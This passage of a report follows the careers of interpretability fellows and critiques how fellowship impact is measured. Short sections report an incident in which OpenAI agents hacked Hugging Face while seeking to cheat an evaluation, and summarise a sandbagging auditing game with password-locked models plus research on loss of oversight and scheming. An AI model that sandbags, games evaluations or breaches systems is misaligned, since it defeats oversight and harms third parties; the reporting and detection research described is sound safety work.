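Sharkey has also moved on from SAEs. His team developed parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simpler parts. He supervises MATS fellows in London and lets them choose their own direction, but asks that their projects at least draw on the ideas behind this work. Goodfire can therefore get to know possible recruits for months, as Google DeepMind does through Nanda. Anyone it hires from Sharkey's stream will likely have experience with the method he hopes will replace SAEs.

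### Goodfire's own fellowship

Like Anthropic, Goodfire now runs a fellowship. Goodfire (2025) invited applications that autumn for several research fellows and research engineering fellows, who would work full-time in its San Francisco office for three months. Each would collaborate with a senior researcher and produce a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure. Exceptional fellows could then move into permanent research jobs. Another version, advertised as *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability*, was a project of one to two months that could also lead to a full-time job.

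Unlike most MATS fellows, Goodfire's fellows contribute to the company's main projects. They also need more experience. Goodfire wanted early- to mid-career people who could already run a project independently, especially good engineers who wanted to move into interpretability. Applicants didn't need a background in interpretability, but they did need deep experience in a related field. The skills Goodfire listed included distributed computing, signal processing and large-scale reinforcement learning.

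An SAE paper from MATS could help an applicant show the necessary independence, but so could several years of work on something else. Bissell said interpretability was badly short of engineers, at Goodfire and elsewhere. Deng had seen experienced physicists and biologists move into the field because it was easy to enter. Former MATS fellows now compete with these people for jobs.

The research topics were also broad. Pearce and Balsam were among the mentors for work on scientific models, while others studied how models memorise their training data or track what characters in a story believe. Two fellows, Eric Bigelow and Daniel Wurgaft, worked on a paper comparing steering with putting examples in a prompt. Bissell said that steering experiments let the team predict how many examples of bad behaviour were needed to jailbreak a model. Goodfire hasn't published how many fellows it has hired.

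### Funding and the demand for researchers

Goodfire raised $7 million in August 2024, two months after it was founded. That was nearly as much as the $8.4 million in traceable grants that paid for most of four MATS rounds. In April 2025, Goodfire announced a $50 million Series A led by Menlo Ventures (*Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*). Anthropic also invested, even though Goodfire would compete with it for interpretability researchers.

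Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced in February 2026 that investors led by B Capital had put in another $150 million, valuing the company at $1.25 billion. Its three rounds total $207 million. Goodfire had a little over 40 employees, so the valuation came to about $30 million per employee. This overstates what investors thought each researcher was worth, because they were also paying for the company's software and customers.

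The field had perhaps 50 full-time positions in April 2024. Less than two years later, Goodfire alone employed nearly that many people, although some of them worked on products or software. Ho was right that a company could grow quickly, and charitable funders had already paid to train some of the people it needed.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI became interested in Goodfire. That July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how their AI had caused security breaches. OpenAI considered paying at least four times Goodfire's February valuation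 to buy it.

Altman took a particular interest in Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at Goodfire, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. So OpenAI was prepared to spend billions on a team that included a former employee. This suggests that experienced interpretability researchers are very scarce, but it is weaker evidence of demand for people who have just finished a fellowship.

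Goodfire turned the offer down because it thought it could be more useful on its own, according to the report, as relayed by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The two companies agreed on a partnership instead. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose researchers would work inside OpenAI: Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce.

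Goodfire's researchers will use the company's software to monitor OpenAI's training runs, find faults and help with alignment. They will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability, but thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Apollo's task is closer to an outside inspection. Its team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company, and will publish two reports.

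Former fellows may now study a frontier lab's private models without being employed by the lab. Goodfire employs MATS alumni, and a MATS alumnus runs Apollo. OpenAI has not said who will be on Goodfire's team, so we don't know whether it includes former fellows. Counting only a lab's employees would miss any fellows who get access to its models this way.

### Other companies

Apollo is the clearest case of an interpretability fellow starting an organisation that did important work on SAEs. It is mainly known for testing whether AI models deceive people, and SAEs were a small part of its work even in its first year.

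At least two other companies founded in 2024 built products on SAEs. Tilde raised $8 million and released Sieve, a set of tools for controlling models with SAEs, a week before Goodfire launched Ember. Tilde later focused on making SAEs and similar tools more efficient to train, for example by building better systems for collecting activations. Reticular, which works on protein models, trained Matryoshka SAEs on the model behind ESMFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. By steering latents, it could change how much of the predicted protein was exposed to the surrounding liquid without changing the sequence.

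Contrary Research mentions no fellowships in its short accounts of either company. Reticular still benefited from MATS, because two MATS fellows had helped design Matryoshka SAEs for language models. Within about a year, Reticular was using the design on proteins.

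## Government, academia and independent research

Joseph Bloom wrote the SAE library SAELens while he was an independent researcher, and he now leads a research team in the British government. At least two other fellows who had worked on SAEs joined the same team. Others relied on successive grants, continued a doctorate or left no public record of a later job.

### From SAELens to the UK AI Security Institute

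Bloom studied computational biology and statistics at the University of Melbourne. According to MATS's *Joseph Bloom*, Neel Nanda mentored him in the winter 2023–24 round. He and Johnny Lin of Neuronpedia then founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. Within a year of his own fellowship, Bloom also supervised the LASR Labs team that described feature absorption in September 2024.

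Sharkey and colleagues still listed him at Decode Research in January 2025. By July he was publishing from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. Affiliations on papers are often slightly out of date, so he could have moved at any time from late 2024 to mid-2025. His last forum post on SAEs was in December 2024.

Bloom first led what he called the White Box Evaluations Team, which he described as "primarily a mechanistic interpretability team". White-box methods examine a model's internals rather than only its inputs and outputs. The team is now called Model Transparency, and Bloom describes its subject more broadly as oversight, meaning whether people can audit AI systems, monitor them and catch them scheming.

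UK AISI's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, describes a team that studies why models are becoming harder to oversee, for example because they recognise tests or because their written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. The team shares its findings with governments and AI companies, and reviews the companies' arguments that their models are safe. It also tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release.

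In May 2026 the team published a report based partly on interviews with 25 experts. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* summarises it. The report describes more than twenty ways in which a model's activations, written reasoning, actions and messages to other AI systems could become less informative to overseers. Interpretability is therefore one part of the team's subject, and SAEs are one interpretability method. The job advertisement mentions SAEs alongside probes and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

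### How far the team uses SAEs

The team's most revealing test of SAEs was part of a game about sandbagging, which is when a model hides what it can do during an evaluation. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

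In its first 160 person-hours, the blue team could not train the models and classified one of the five correctly. Linear probes for deception detected one of the sandbaggers, but the odd habits also triggered them. In another 80 hours, the blue team could train the models on a few correct answers. A single example was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on that kind of task, but honest models sometimes improved too, so the blue team still classified only two of the five correctly.

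The blue team didn't use SAEs, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, knowing the answers, the researchers tried the SAE that Goodfire had released for Llama 3.3 70B. The red team had made both sandbaggers from that model. One latent was labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". Its activity rose more from ordinary chats to tests in one sandbagger than in the original Llama.

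An auditor could easily have missed this possible clue because the latent was not among the most active ones. Its strength also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging, and the blue team did not have the original model for comparison. False alarms were also possible, since the most active latent in the ordinary Llama on the tests was one for refusing unethical requests, although the model had not openly refused anything. The researchers remained "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped the blue team.

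At least five of the paper's ten authors from the institute (Bloom, Jordan Taylor, Connor Kissane, Satvik Golechha and Kola Ayonrinde) had co-written research on SAEs, so lack of experience does not explain this lukewarm result. The team has since worked on other white-box methods. Its tool vLLM-Lens is for methods such as probes, steering and activation oracles, and Sid Black describes it as 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single GPU.

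### The institute as an employer

Taylor did join the same institute. He was a MATS fellow in winter 2023–24 under Lee Sharkey and Dan Braun, with whom he wrote the paper on end-to-end SAEs. Taylor then interned at the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, where he looked for unusual activation patterns that might reveal a jailbreak or a hidden trigger. He also finished a PhD in Australia on methods for simulating quantum materials. He was first author of the sandbagging paper and the May 2026 report, *Loss of Oversight*.

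Kissane's name is on *White Box Control at UK AISI*, a July 2025 update by Bloom, Taylor and colleagues, and he was still at the institute that December. He had often published with Nanda and Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind, but his next known post was with Bloom, another co-author of the paper on attention outputs. It isn't public whether Bloom recruited him, but that would fit the pattern at Google DeepMind, where people often hired researchers they had already worked with.

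The institute's advertisement lists SAE experience and training through MATS or a similar programme as useful but not essential for research scientists. Blog posts count towards a candidate's record, which helps people whose best work appeared on a forum. Like other employers, the institute now wants staff who can supervise AI agents and check their work.

UK AISI pays much less than a frontier lab. It expected to offer £85,000 to £95,000 for the role, or up to £115,000 for an exceptional candidate, plus a generous pension. Anthropic's salaries for interpretability researchers have started at $315,000, more than twice as much.

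Bloom gave his reasons for working there anyway in *Joseph Bloom's Shortform*. He wrote that the institute has good relationships with ministers' advisers and AI companies, so its findings can influence either. Its staff can't have significant conflicts of interest, and many senior people have chosen not to work at a frontier lab when they could, so they have little reason to flatter one. He conceded that junior colleagues might still hope to move on to a lab.

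Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, expected to give up most technical safety research when he left DeepMind for the government. He writes in *Reflections on AISI* that he was wrong, and that there was far more room for independent work than he had thought. He still believes that research requiring full access to the internals of the most advanced models is easiest inside a company. This limits a white-box team more than most, and Bloom's team has run many of its experiments on open models such as Llama.

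### Doctorates, grants and a small laboratory

Patrick Leask probably began his doctorate before his fellowship, and his fellowship work seems to have fed into it. Durham University's page on him lists him as a postgraduate student in computer science. The page on him from AI Forensics, a research project funded by the Volkswagen Foundation, calls him a PhD candidate and lists work by him from November 2023 onwards, before any of his SAE papers. In July 2025 he presented his own method for splitting activations into parts, designed to be practical on large models.

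Adam Karvonen had no research degree. After programming robots and machine tools, he earned a bachelor's degree and worked as a research engineer at the software company Galois until February 2024. He started at MATS that April under Nanda, then won a grant for a year of independent research. He later returned to MATS under Owain Evans, probably in the summer 2025 round.

He also worked as a consultant from September 2024 to January 2025, using SAE steering to stop a start-up's model from writing unwanted code. He is the first-named author of the post in which Tilde presented this work as Sieve, so a former fellow worked directly on one of the first commercial uses of SAEs. His CV doesn't say he joined Tilde as an employee.

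MATS's page *Robert Krzyzanowski* lists his organisation as Poseidon Research but quotes him calling himself an independent researcher. Both can be true, because Poseidon is a small independent laboratory in New York that studies how models reason and hide information. It has advertised a one-year contract, funded by a charitable grant, with a salary of $100,000 to $150,000. If Krzyzanowski's terms are similar, he has a salary and colleagues but little more job security than an independent researcher. After the paper on attention outputs, he worked with Nanda and Conmy on whether models' written reasoning is faithful.

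David Chanin went from LASR Labs to MATS, and in 2026 he was still publishing SAE research from his MATS extension. He also helps maintain SAELens. No employer beyond these programs was found.

| Researcher | Last known position | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Bloom | Head of Model Transparency, UK AISI | 2026 |
| Jordan Taylor | Research scientist, UK AISI | May 2026 |
| Connor Kissane | UK AISI | December 2025 |
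| Patrick Leask | PhD candidate, Durham University | July 2025 |
| Adam Karvonen | Second MATS fellowship | Probably 2025 |
| Robert Krzyzanowski | Poseidon Research | 2026 |
| David Chanin | MATS extension; SAELens | 2026 |
| Bart Bussmann | Not found | |
| Can Rager | Not found | |
| Jacob Dunefsky | Not found | |
| Philippe Chlenski | Not found | |
| Logan Riggs | Not found | |
| Aidan Ewart | Not found | |
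| Robert Huben | Not found | |

Someone who takes an ordinary software job or starts a doctorate has less reason to announce it than someone who joins a well-known lab, so the blanks for these seven people don't mean they failed to find work. Riggs, for example, kept working on SAEs into 2024 and co-wrote a paper that year with Karvonen, Rager and Sam Marks.

### Tools for people without an employer

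A lab gives its researchers trained SAEs, software for studying them and colleagues who know how to use both. In 2024, independent researchers got much of this from three free projects.

Bloom and Chanin maintain SAELens, which about 1,000 people have bookmarked on the code-sharing site GitHub. Another library for training SAEs, dictionary_learning, is on Marks's GitHub account. In September 2023, Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* recorded a grant of $116,072 for his postdoctoral work there. Karvonen also helped develop and maintain the library, so it did not depend solely on Marks, who later went to Anthropic.

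Neuronpedia began in summer 2023 as a website about single neurons. Lin, a former Apple engineer, turned explaining them into a role-playing game. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players wrote more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored better than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024, at Bloom's suggestion, Lin dropped it and rebuilt the site for people studying SAEs. By March 2025 it held more than 60 million latents and other features from 11 models, and anyone could copy the code and data.

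Frontier labs also benefited from this. When Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, Decode Research set out to make 40 million pages showing what Gemma Scope's latents respond to. Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards* shows that the organization asked for charitable funding to pay for the computing, at the suggestion of Nanda, who led the Google team. Neuronpedia has since worked with Anthropic too.

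Maintaining a tool also helped people's careers by bringing them collaborators and showing strangers that they could write reliable code, which a short paper does not show. UK AISI counts strong open-source contributions in an engineer's favour. By the end of 2025, Bloom had published SAE research with seven of the other 13 people in the table, according to ML Anthology's *Bloom, Joseph Isaac*. He probably knew more researchers in the field than many people with permanent jobs in it.

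### Living on grants

Independent researchers usually have to raise their own money, often for only a few months at a time. Some of it comes through regrantors, people who receive a budget from Manifund to grant as they see fit. Manifund lists recent grants by Nanda of $5,400 for interpretability research in spring 2026 and $15,000 for research from February to June. The descriptions don't show how much was for living costs and how much for computing. Even the larger grant comes to $3,000 a month, less than the MATS stipend.

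The tools depended on similar funding. One year of support from the Long-Term Future Fund let Lin work full-time on Neuronpedia's move to SAEs. After Bloom left for the institute, Curt Tigges, Decode's other main researcher, also left. Nanda asked Chanin to apply for a grant to work on SAELens and, according to Manifund's *Support for SAELens and other Decode Research Projects*, funded the request in full. A single grantmaker could therefore fund expert work on a widely used library, but the library's future also depended heavily on his judgement.

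In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes. Most of them had finished before SAEs became popular, but their working conditions were much the same as those of SAE researchers. One had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short-term grants "too stressful". Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said that friends from MATS had made a great difference.

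Shared offices partly remedy this. One respondent had joined LISA, an AI safety office in London, through MATS and met people there from several organisations and research groups. MATS now runs its extension in London as well. Money alone doesn't provide everything a workplace does. Among respondents, 46% wanted more connections to collaborators and 39% wanted job recommendations. One planned to choose projects that connected with other people's work, to avoid producing a result that won some approval on a forum and then disappeared.

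The forum can also lead to collaborations that would be difficult between teams at competing companies. When Bussmann saw that someone else had results on Matryoshka SAEs, he shared some unpublished findings and offered to collaborate, or at least to make sure they didn't duplicate each other's work. He and Noa Nabeshima published their joint paper in 2025.

### Destination or waiting room

The three fellows at UK AISI were independent only briefly before taking stable research jobs there. Their SAE papers came out in 2024, and all three were at the institute by July 2025. In between, Bloom built an organisation, and Taylor spent part of the time on an internship and a doctorate.

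Karvonen stayed independent for longer. He had a fellowship, a grant, some consulting work and another fellowship in a little over a year, and did most of his SAE research during that time. It is unclear from the dates whether he preferred this freedom to a job or hadn't found the right one, and the same is true of Chanin.

A repeat fellowship makes it easier to continue research without a permanent job, because it provides a new mentor, an office and a stipend. It can also let researchers delay deciding what to do next. One alumnus in the MATS survey worried that having attended once would make it harder to get in again.

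None of the seven people with a known position clearly chose to stay independent permanently. Krzyzanowski may come closest, but he has joined a laboratory. The longest-lived independent venture among them is Neuronpedia, now in its fourth year, whose founder was never known as a fellow. Decode still asks the public for donations to support Neuronpedia.

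## How many fellows took each route, and what the fellowships caused

Most MATS alumni who answer its surveys work on AI safety. Jobs at frontier labs are much rarer, at least among fellows known to have worked on SAEs. Nobody has shown how many fellows would have had similar careers without a fellowship, because no programme has published a comparison of its fellows with the applicants it turned down.

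### Nanda's former fellows

In August 2025, Neel Nanda told prospective applicants that he had mentored about 50 people in three years. Of these, he said, seven (about 14%) were doing interpretability research at frontier labs and two (about 4%) were leading research teams at UK AISI.

Nanda presumably keeps track of his former fellows, so his count doesn't depend on who replied to a survey. But the 50 probably include eight people who were still on the programme, and without them the seven would be 17% of 42. He also left out alumni who did other safety work at a lab, joined a company such as Goodfire, or worked at UK AISI without leading a team. The 14% therefore understates how many found good research jobs. It is probably too high for fellows with other mentors, since few mentors run a team that can hire the people they train.

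The count covers every topic Nanda has supervised, so the 14% is not a success rate for SAE projects. He named only one of the seven, Arthur Conmy. The others may include Josh Engels, Wes Gurnee and Callum McDougall. Of these four, only Engels is known to have studied SAEs as a fellow, and he found that they rarely improved probes.

### Fellows who worked on SAEs

MATS names the fellows on many of its papers, which allows a rough count of those who worked on SAEs. On its page for summer 2024, a round with about 90 fellows and 40 mentors, MATS credits Patrick Leask and Bart Bussmann with BatchTopK, and Adam Karvonen and Can Rager with tests of how well SAEs can remove a chosen concept. It also credits two other fellows, Kola Ayonrinde, who later joined UK AISI, and Michael Pearce, now at Goodfire, with a paper that judges SAEs by how briefly they can describe a model's activations.

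With these six, 15 MATS fellows are known to have worked on SAEs.

| Last known position | Fellows | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | Cunningham, Engels | 2 |
| UK AISI | Ayonrinde, Bloom, Kissane, Taylor | 4 |
| Goodfire | Pearce | 1 |
| Small research laboratory | Krzyzanowski | 1 |
| Doctorate | Leask | 1 |
| Another fellowship or an extension | Chanin, Karvonen | 2 |
| Not found | Bussmann, Chlenski, Dunefsky, Rager | 4 |

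Two of the 15 fellows (13%) went to a frontier lab, and four went to UK AISI. If all four fellows without a known position had joined labs, the labs' share would be 40%. That seems unlikely, because researchers at labs tend to appear as authors on papers.

A bigger problem is that the table leaves out fellows who abandoned their SAE projects, because those projects left no paper to find. About 28 fellows worked on interpretability in winter 2023–24 alone, and the table has only 15. Fellows who abandoned SAE projects were probably less likely to get research jobs, so the true shares for labs and the institute are likely to be lower.

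### Who answered the surveys

MATS's 2024 survey of its first four programmes, which ran from late 2021 to summer 2023, received 72 responses. Of the respondents, 49% had jobs or internships in AI alignment or control (research on keeping AI systems safe even if they try to misbehave), and 29% did alignment research independently. Together, these two groups made up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

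The 72 were 46% of all alumni, so there were about 157 alumni and about 85 didn't answer. If none of the 85 did alignment work, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. For anything in between:

```
true share = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q = 0.36 + 0.54q
```

Here q is the share of non-respondents who did alignment work. Neither extreme is plausible, but people who have left a field have less reason to fill in a survey about it. If non-respondents did alignment work half as often as respondents, the true share was 57%. For the true share to reach 75%, nearly three-quarters of non-respondents would need to have done alignment work.

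The same calculation works for other figures:

| Group | Answers | Reported share | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four programmes, any alignment work | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36–90% |
| First four programmes, jobs and internships only | 72 of about 157 | 49% | 22–76% |
| 2024 extension, full-time on AI safety | 18 of 36 | 61% | 31–81% |

The 2024 survey also mostly predates the SAE boom. The last round it covered was summer 2023, when about a fifth of final projects involved mechanistic interpretability. About half of the closing talks did the following winter.

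One respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. In a later correction, MATS mentioned three such alumni, two of whom had answered too late to be included in the statistics. Two of the three worked on pretraining at Anthropic. MATS staff have since put the ratio of safety jobs to capabilities jobs among alumni at 8 to 1, which is a much larger share for capabilities than in the survey.

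MATS has published newer figures, but with less detail. When inviting applications for summer 2026, it wrote that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and around 10% had co-founded AI safety start-ups. In a version sent to a mailing list, MATS applied both figures only to people who had graduated before 2025. Its application page now puts the first figure at 75%, for alumni from before 2026. None of these announcements includes a response rate or a definition of which jobs count, so it is unclear whether the 75% includes people living on short grants.

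MATS had roughly 300 alumni at the end of 2024 and 446 about a year later. If it calculated the share working in the field the same way both times, the drop from 80% to 75% means that only about 64% of the newer alumni were working in the field. But they had less time to find jobs, and a small change in how MATS counted could produce the same drop.

A survey from the third quarter of 2025 covers more recent rounds, but it doesn't cover the important ones, winter 2023–24 and summer 2024, very well. An unsigned MATS page analyses 106 of the 123 responses. Only ten came from people whose last round was winter 2023–24 or its extension, though there were 63 fellows that winter. Another 23 came from people whose last round was summer 2024, which had about 90 fellows.

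The page is also unreliable on employment. Its summary says 50% to 80% or more work at AI safety organisations, while its table puts every round between 83% and 100%. Another column, headed "frontier lab", ranges from 50% to 100% but is not defined, so it can't be used as a hiring rate.

### Nine months after the SAE boom

The best follow-up of fellows from the SAE boom covers the 36 who took the extension after the winter 2023–24 round. The extension ended in July 2024, and about five months later MATS got answers from 18 of them. Six were doing independent research, four were working on doctorates and three were unemployed. MATS gives two figures for the share at established safety organisations, 6% in its summary and about 17% in the text.

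Most of the fellows had hoped to join a frontier lab. Some had tried and failed, and MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded, although one person had taken a technical job outside safety at a lab.

Mentors had been much more optimistic, estimating that 41% could get an offer from a lab's safety team within a year. Nine months later there was little sign of such offers, even though the extension had selected for fellows with a mentor's endorsement and a good research plan. This doesn't strictly contradict the estimate, since half the group didn't answer and some may not have applied. But anyone who took up SAEs in 2024 expecting a job at a lab was probably disappointed, at least at first.

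Some fellows from that winter, such as Bloom and Taylor, took longer to find a research job. Many fellows told MATS that labs wanted three to five years of engineering experience, which a fellowship extension could not provide.

### What alumni credit the fellowship with

In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This is presumably 78% of the 68% of respondents who had published any alignment research, or about 38 people. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

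"Possibly" and "probably" mean very different things. Suppose 78 out of 100 published alumni gave one of these answers. If they all said "possibly" and meant a one in four chance, about 20 publications would be missing without MATS. If they all said "probably" and meant three in four, about 59 would be. MATS could narrow this range by publishing the count for each answer.

Among surveyed alumni who had got past a first job interview, 49% said the fellowship had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer could recognise. Another 8% said it had not helped.

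Alumni gave similar answers in 2025. Asked how MATS had helped them, 32 named skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. According to the page's summary, alumni named skill less often than connections and credentials, but skill comes first in the page's table. The other three answers do outnumber skill when added together, with a total of 75, but people could choose more than one answer, so those 75 answers may come from far fewer people.

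If a fellowship makes someone a better researcher, their employer gets more research done. If it only strengthens their résumé, it may just move them ahead of an equally good candidate, though it can still save the employer time in finding someone suitable. Alumni can't easily tell which happened, because they know that an interviewer asked about their paper but not how much they would have learned in three months somewhere else.

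A few fellows thought they had lost something by doing the fellowship. One former machine learning engineer suspected that they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. That is a real disadvantage for someone who wants to work at a lab, where engineering skill matters a lot.

### Strong candidates to begin with

Nanda acknowledges that Conmy and Engels had each written several great interpretability papers before he mentored them, though both told him that his mentoring had still helped a fair amount. Without him, they might have joined a different team, but at least one of them would very likely have found a research job. His fellowship may have made a bigger difference to fellows who arrived with very little interpretability experience.

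Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist from outside AI safety, thinks this problem affects the whole survey. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), she points out that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment research anyway. MATS may therefore be measuring how well it selects people and reporting that as how much it helps them.

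The 30% figure is weaker evidence than she suggests. Alumni answered after learning what the fellowship was like, and someone may be willing to work unpaid because they can't get a good mentor any other way. A motivated person working alone would have had neither a mentor nor other fellows. In the same survey, 72% called mentorship the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows.

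MATS has better evidence from the winter 2023–24 fellows, because it asked them at the start what they would most likely be doing if the programme didn't exist. Of the 63, 24% expected to be doing independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one. Another 21% expected to be at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% expected to be taking classes. So more than a third expected to do alignment research anyway, mostly without a mentor, though they couldn't know whether it would have led to a job.

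One of them would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in Berkeley. If MATS alone had disappeared, other programmes could have taken some of its fellows and mentors. The effect of MATS is therefore smaller than the effect of fellowships as a whole, and a survey about one programme can't measure the larger effect.

Even if a fellow would not have got a job without the fellowship, the field may have gained little. Thomas-Walters asks whether the employer would have found someone equally good. Suppose 75 of 100 fellows end up in the field, but 50 of them would have got there anyway, so the fellowship changed 25 careers. If 15 of those 25 took jobs that an equally good candidate would have filled, only the other ten clearly add to the field's research. The gain is larger if the displaced candidates find other work in the field.

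This is a serious concern for SAE researchers, because many people competed for few jobs in mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Competition has probably increased since then. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field is short of experienced mentors and managers. The concern applies less to people who create jobs. If Marius Hobbhahn is right that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, nobody else would have filled the posts there.

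None of the programmes she examined has asked employers who they would have hired otherwise. A hiring manager could answer that question in a minute or two, just after making an offer.

### An estimate for a different programme

Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* is the closest thing to an outside estimate of a programme's effect. The camp puts newcomers into part-time research teams for a few months. For the assessment, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps and found that 21 (20.8%) had published on AI only after the camp, not counting the camp project itself. Excluding everyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field left eight people (7.9%) whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

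A survey gave a much wider range, from 1.6% to 16.7%. The upper figure is the share of respondents, four of 24, who said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. The lower figure assumes it was pivotal for none of the people who didn't respond, which makes the share four of 249. The authors settled on an estimate of 5% to 10%, which put the cost of each new researcher at roughly $12,000 to $30,000.

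There was no control group, so some of the eight might have become researchers anyway. The camp's organisers commissioned the work, and Arb Research's directors are former participants, as the authors disclose. Still, removing people with earlier experience cut the apparent effect by more than 60%. MATS has published no similar adjustment, which would exclude someone like Engels.

MATS costs about $35,000 per fellow, so its cost per new researcher would be higher than the camp's even if every fellow became a researcher because of the programme.

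Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-founder and chief executive, thinks this is the wrong measure. He wrote in response to the assessment that MATS aims more to speed up people's development than to convert them to the field. Becoming a researcher takes years and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. Without programmes like MATS, he argued, junior researchers would move to a research hub on a small grant and hope that a mentor answered their emails.

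It makes sense to measure how much sooner fellows start research jobs. If a fellowship gets 100 people into these jobs six months earlier than otherwise, the field gains 50 years of work. A survey three years later would miss this gain, because by then similar people who had never been fellows would have jobs too. Placement rates make the gain look much larger than it is, as if the fellowship had produced 100 whole careers.

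Alumni gave modest estimates of the time they saved. In the 2024 survey, 10% said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. People whose work would not have existed without MATS had less reason to choose these answers. Jesse Hoogland, who co-founded the research organisation Timaeus after his fellowship, thought its research agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but more than a year later.

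### What a fair comparison would need

Thomas-Walters examined 17 AI safety training programmes, including MATS, LASR Labs, SPAR and the Anthropic Fellows Program. None had published a comparison group or followed up the applicants it rejected. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security, but it makes this claim only in its recruitment posts.

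She proposes using regression discontinuity, which compares applicants who only just got in with those who only just missed out. The two groups are nearly equally good, so if those who got in do much better afterwards, the fellowship is the likely cause. She suggests checking who works full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could find most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings without a survey, but they would need applicants' consent, or another legal basis, to use the old application scores.

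The method works only if small differences in score mean little. As evidence, Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's early and later ratings of 60 junior AI safety researchers on a ten-point scale. The average rating barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. If changes of this size are independent and follow a bell curve, two people who start half a point apart will swap places about 40% of the time, compared with about 6% for two people who start three points apart. Scores can therefore separate strong applicants from weak ones, but they do little to distinguish between applicants near the cut-off.

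The main difficulty in comparing applicants who just got in with those who just missed out is that there are too few of them. Suppose 75% of the first group work in the field after 18 months, compared with 60% of the second. A simple comparison would need about 150 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. No single round of MATS has had that many fellows, let alone that many near the cut-off, so a study would have to combine several rounds or programmes.

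MATS's selection process also makes the fellowship's effect hard to measure. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, and MATS scored those on its main research track, weighting research skills at 50%, technical ability at 35% and soft skills at 15%. About 600 passed a sharp cut-off and applied to individual mentors, and about 120 got offers. Passing the cut-off therefore gave applicants about a one in five chance of a place, and probably less if they had barely passed. If a place raises someone's chance of a career in the field by 15 percentage points, passing the cut-off raises it by at most three, which is far too little to detect by comparing applicants just above and below it.

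The mentors' own rankings would be a better way to estimate what the fellowships caused. Each mentor ranks applicants, the top few get offers, and the next few go on a waiting list. A study could compare the lowest-ranked applicant each mentor accepted with the highest-ranked one they didn't, then combine the results across mentors.

Nanda chose ten of the 30 people in his winter 2023–24 online phase to do research in Berkeley. The 20 he did not choose already form a small comparison group for SAEs, since they had shown similar interest and had much of the same training. Comparing the two groups would show what the research phase added, although Nanda chose the ten because they had done better, and groups this small could reveal only a very large effect.

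Some rejected applicants get in later or by another route. In 2026, 569 applicants, about 26%, had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. In a later round of Nanda's stream, five people who missed out on a research place with him found other MATS mentors. A study should keep such people in the rejected group, because moving them after they succeed would make the rest of the group look worse. But keeping them there would make the study underestimate the effect of taking part, since some of the rejected group took part too.

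Some critics of the proposal object that most of a programme's benefit may come from a few exceptional fellows, who are never near the cut-off. Thomas-Walters replies that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. A funder could use her method to judge whether ten more places are worth paying for, but not whether the programme should exist.

A commenter with experience in global health suggested choosing one round of fellows at random from the best applicants, which would give stronger evidence. Kidd doubted that this was worth doing, because mentors volunteer their time and want to pick their own fellows, and because results would take 6 to 18 months, which he considers a long time when advanced AI may be only a few years away. These objections to a lottery are reasonable, but they don't apply to looking up past applicants.

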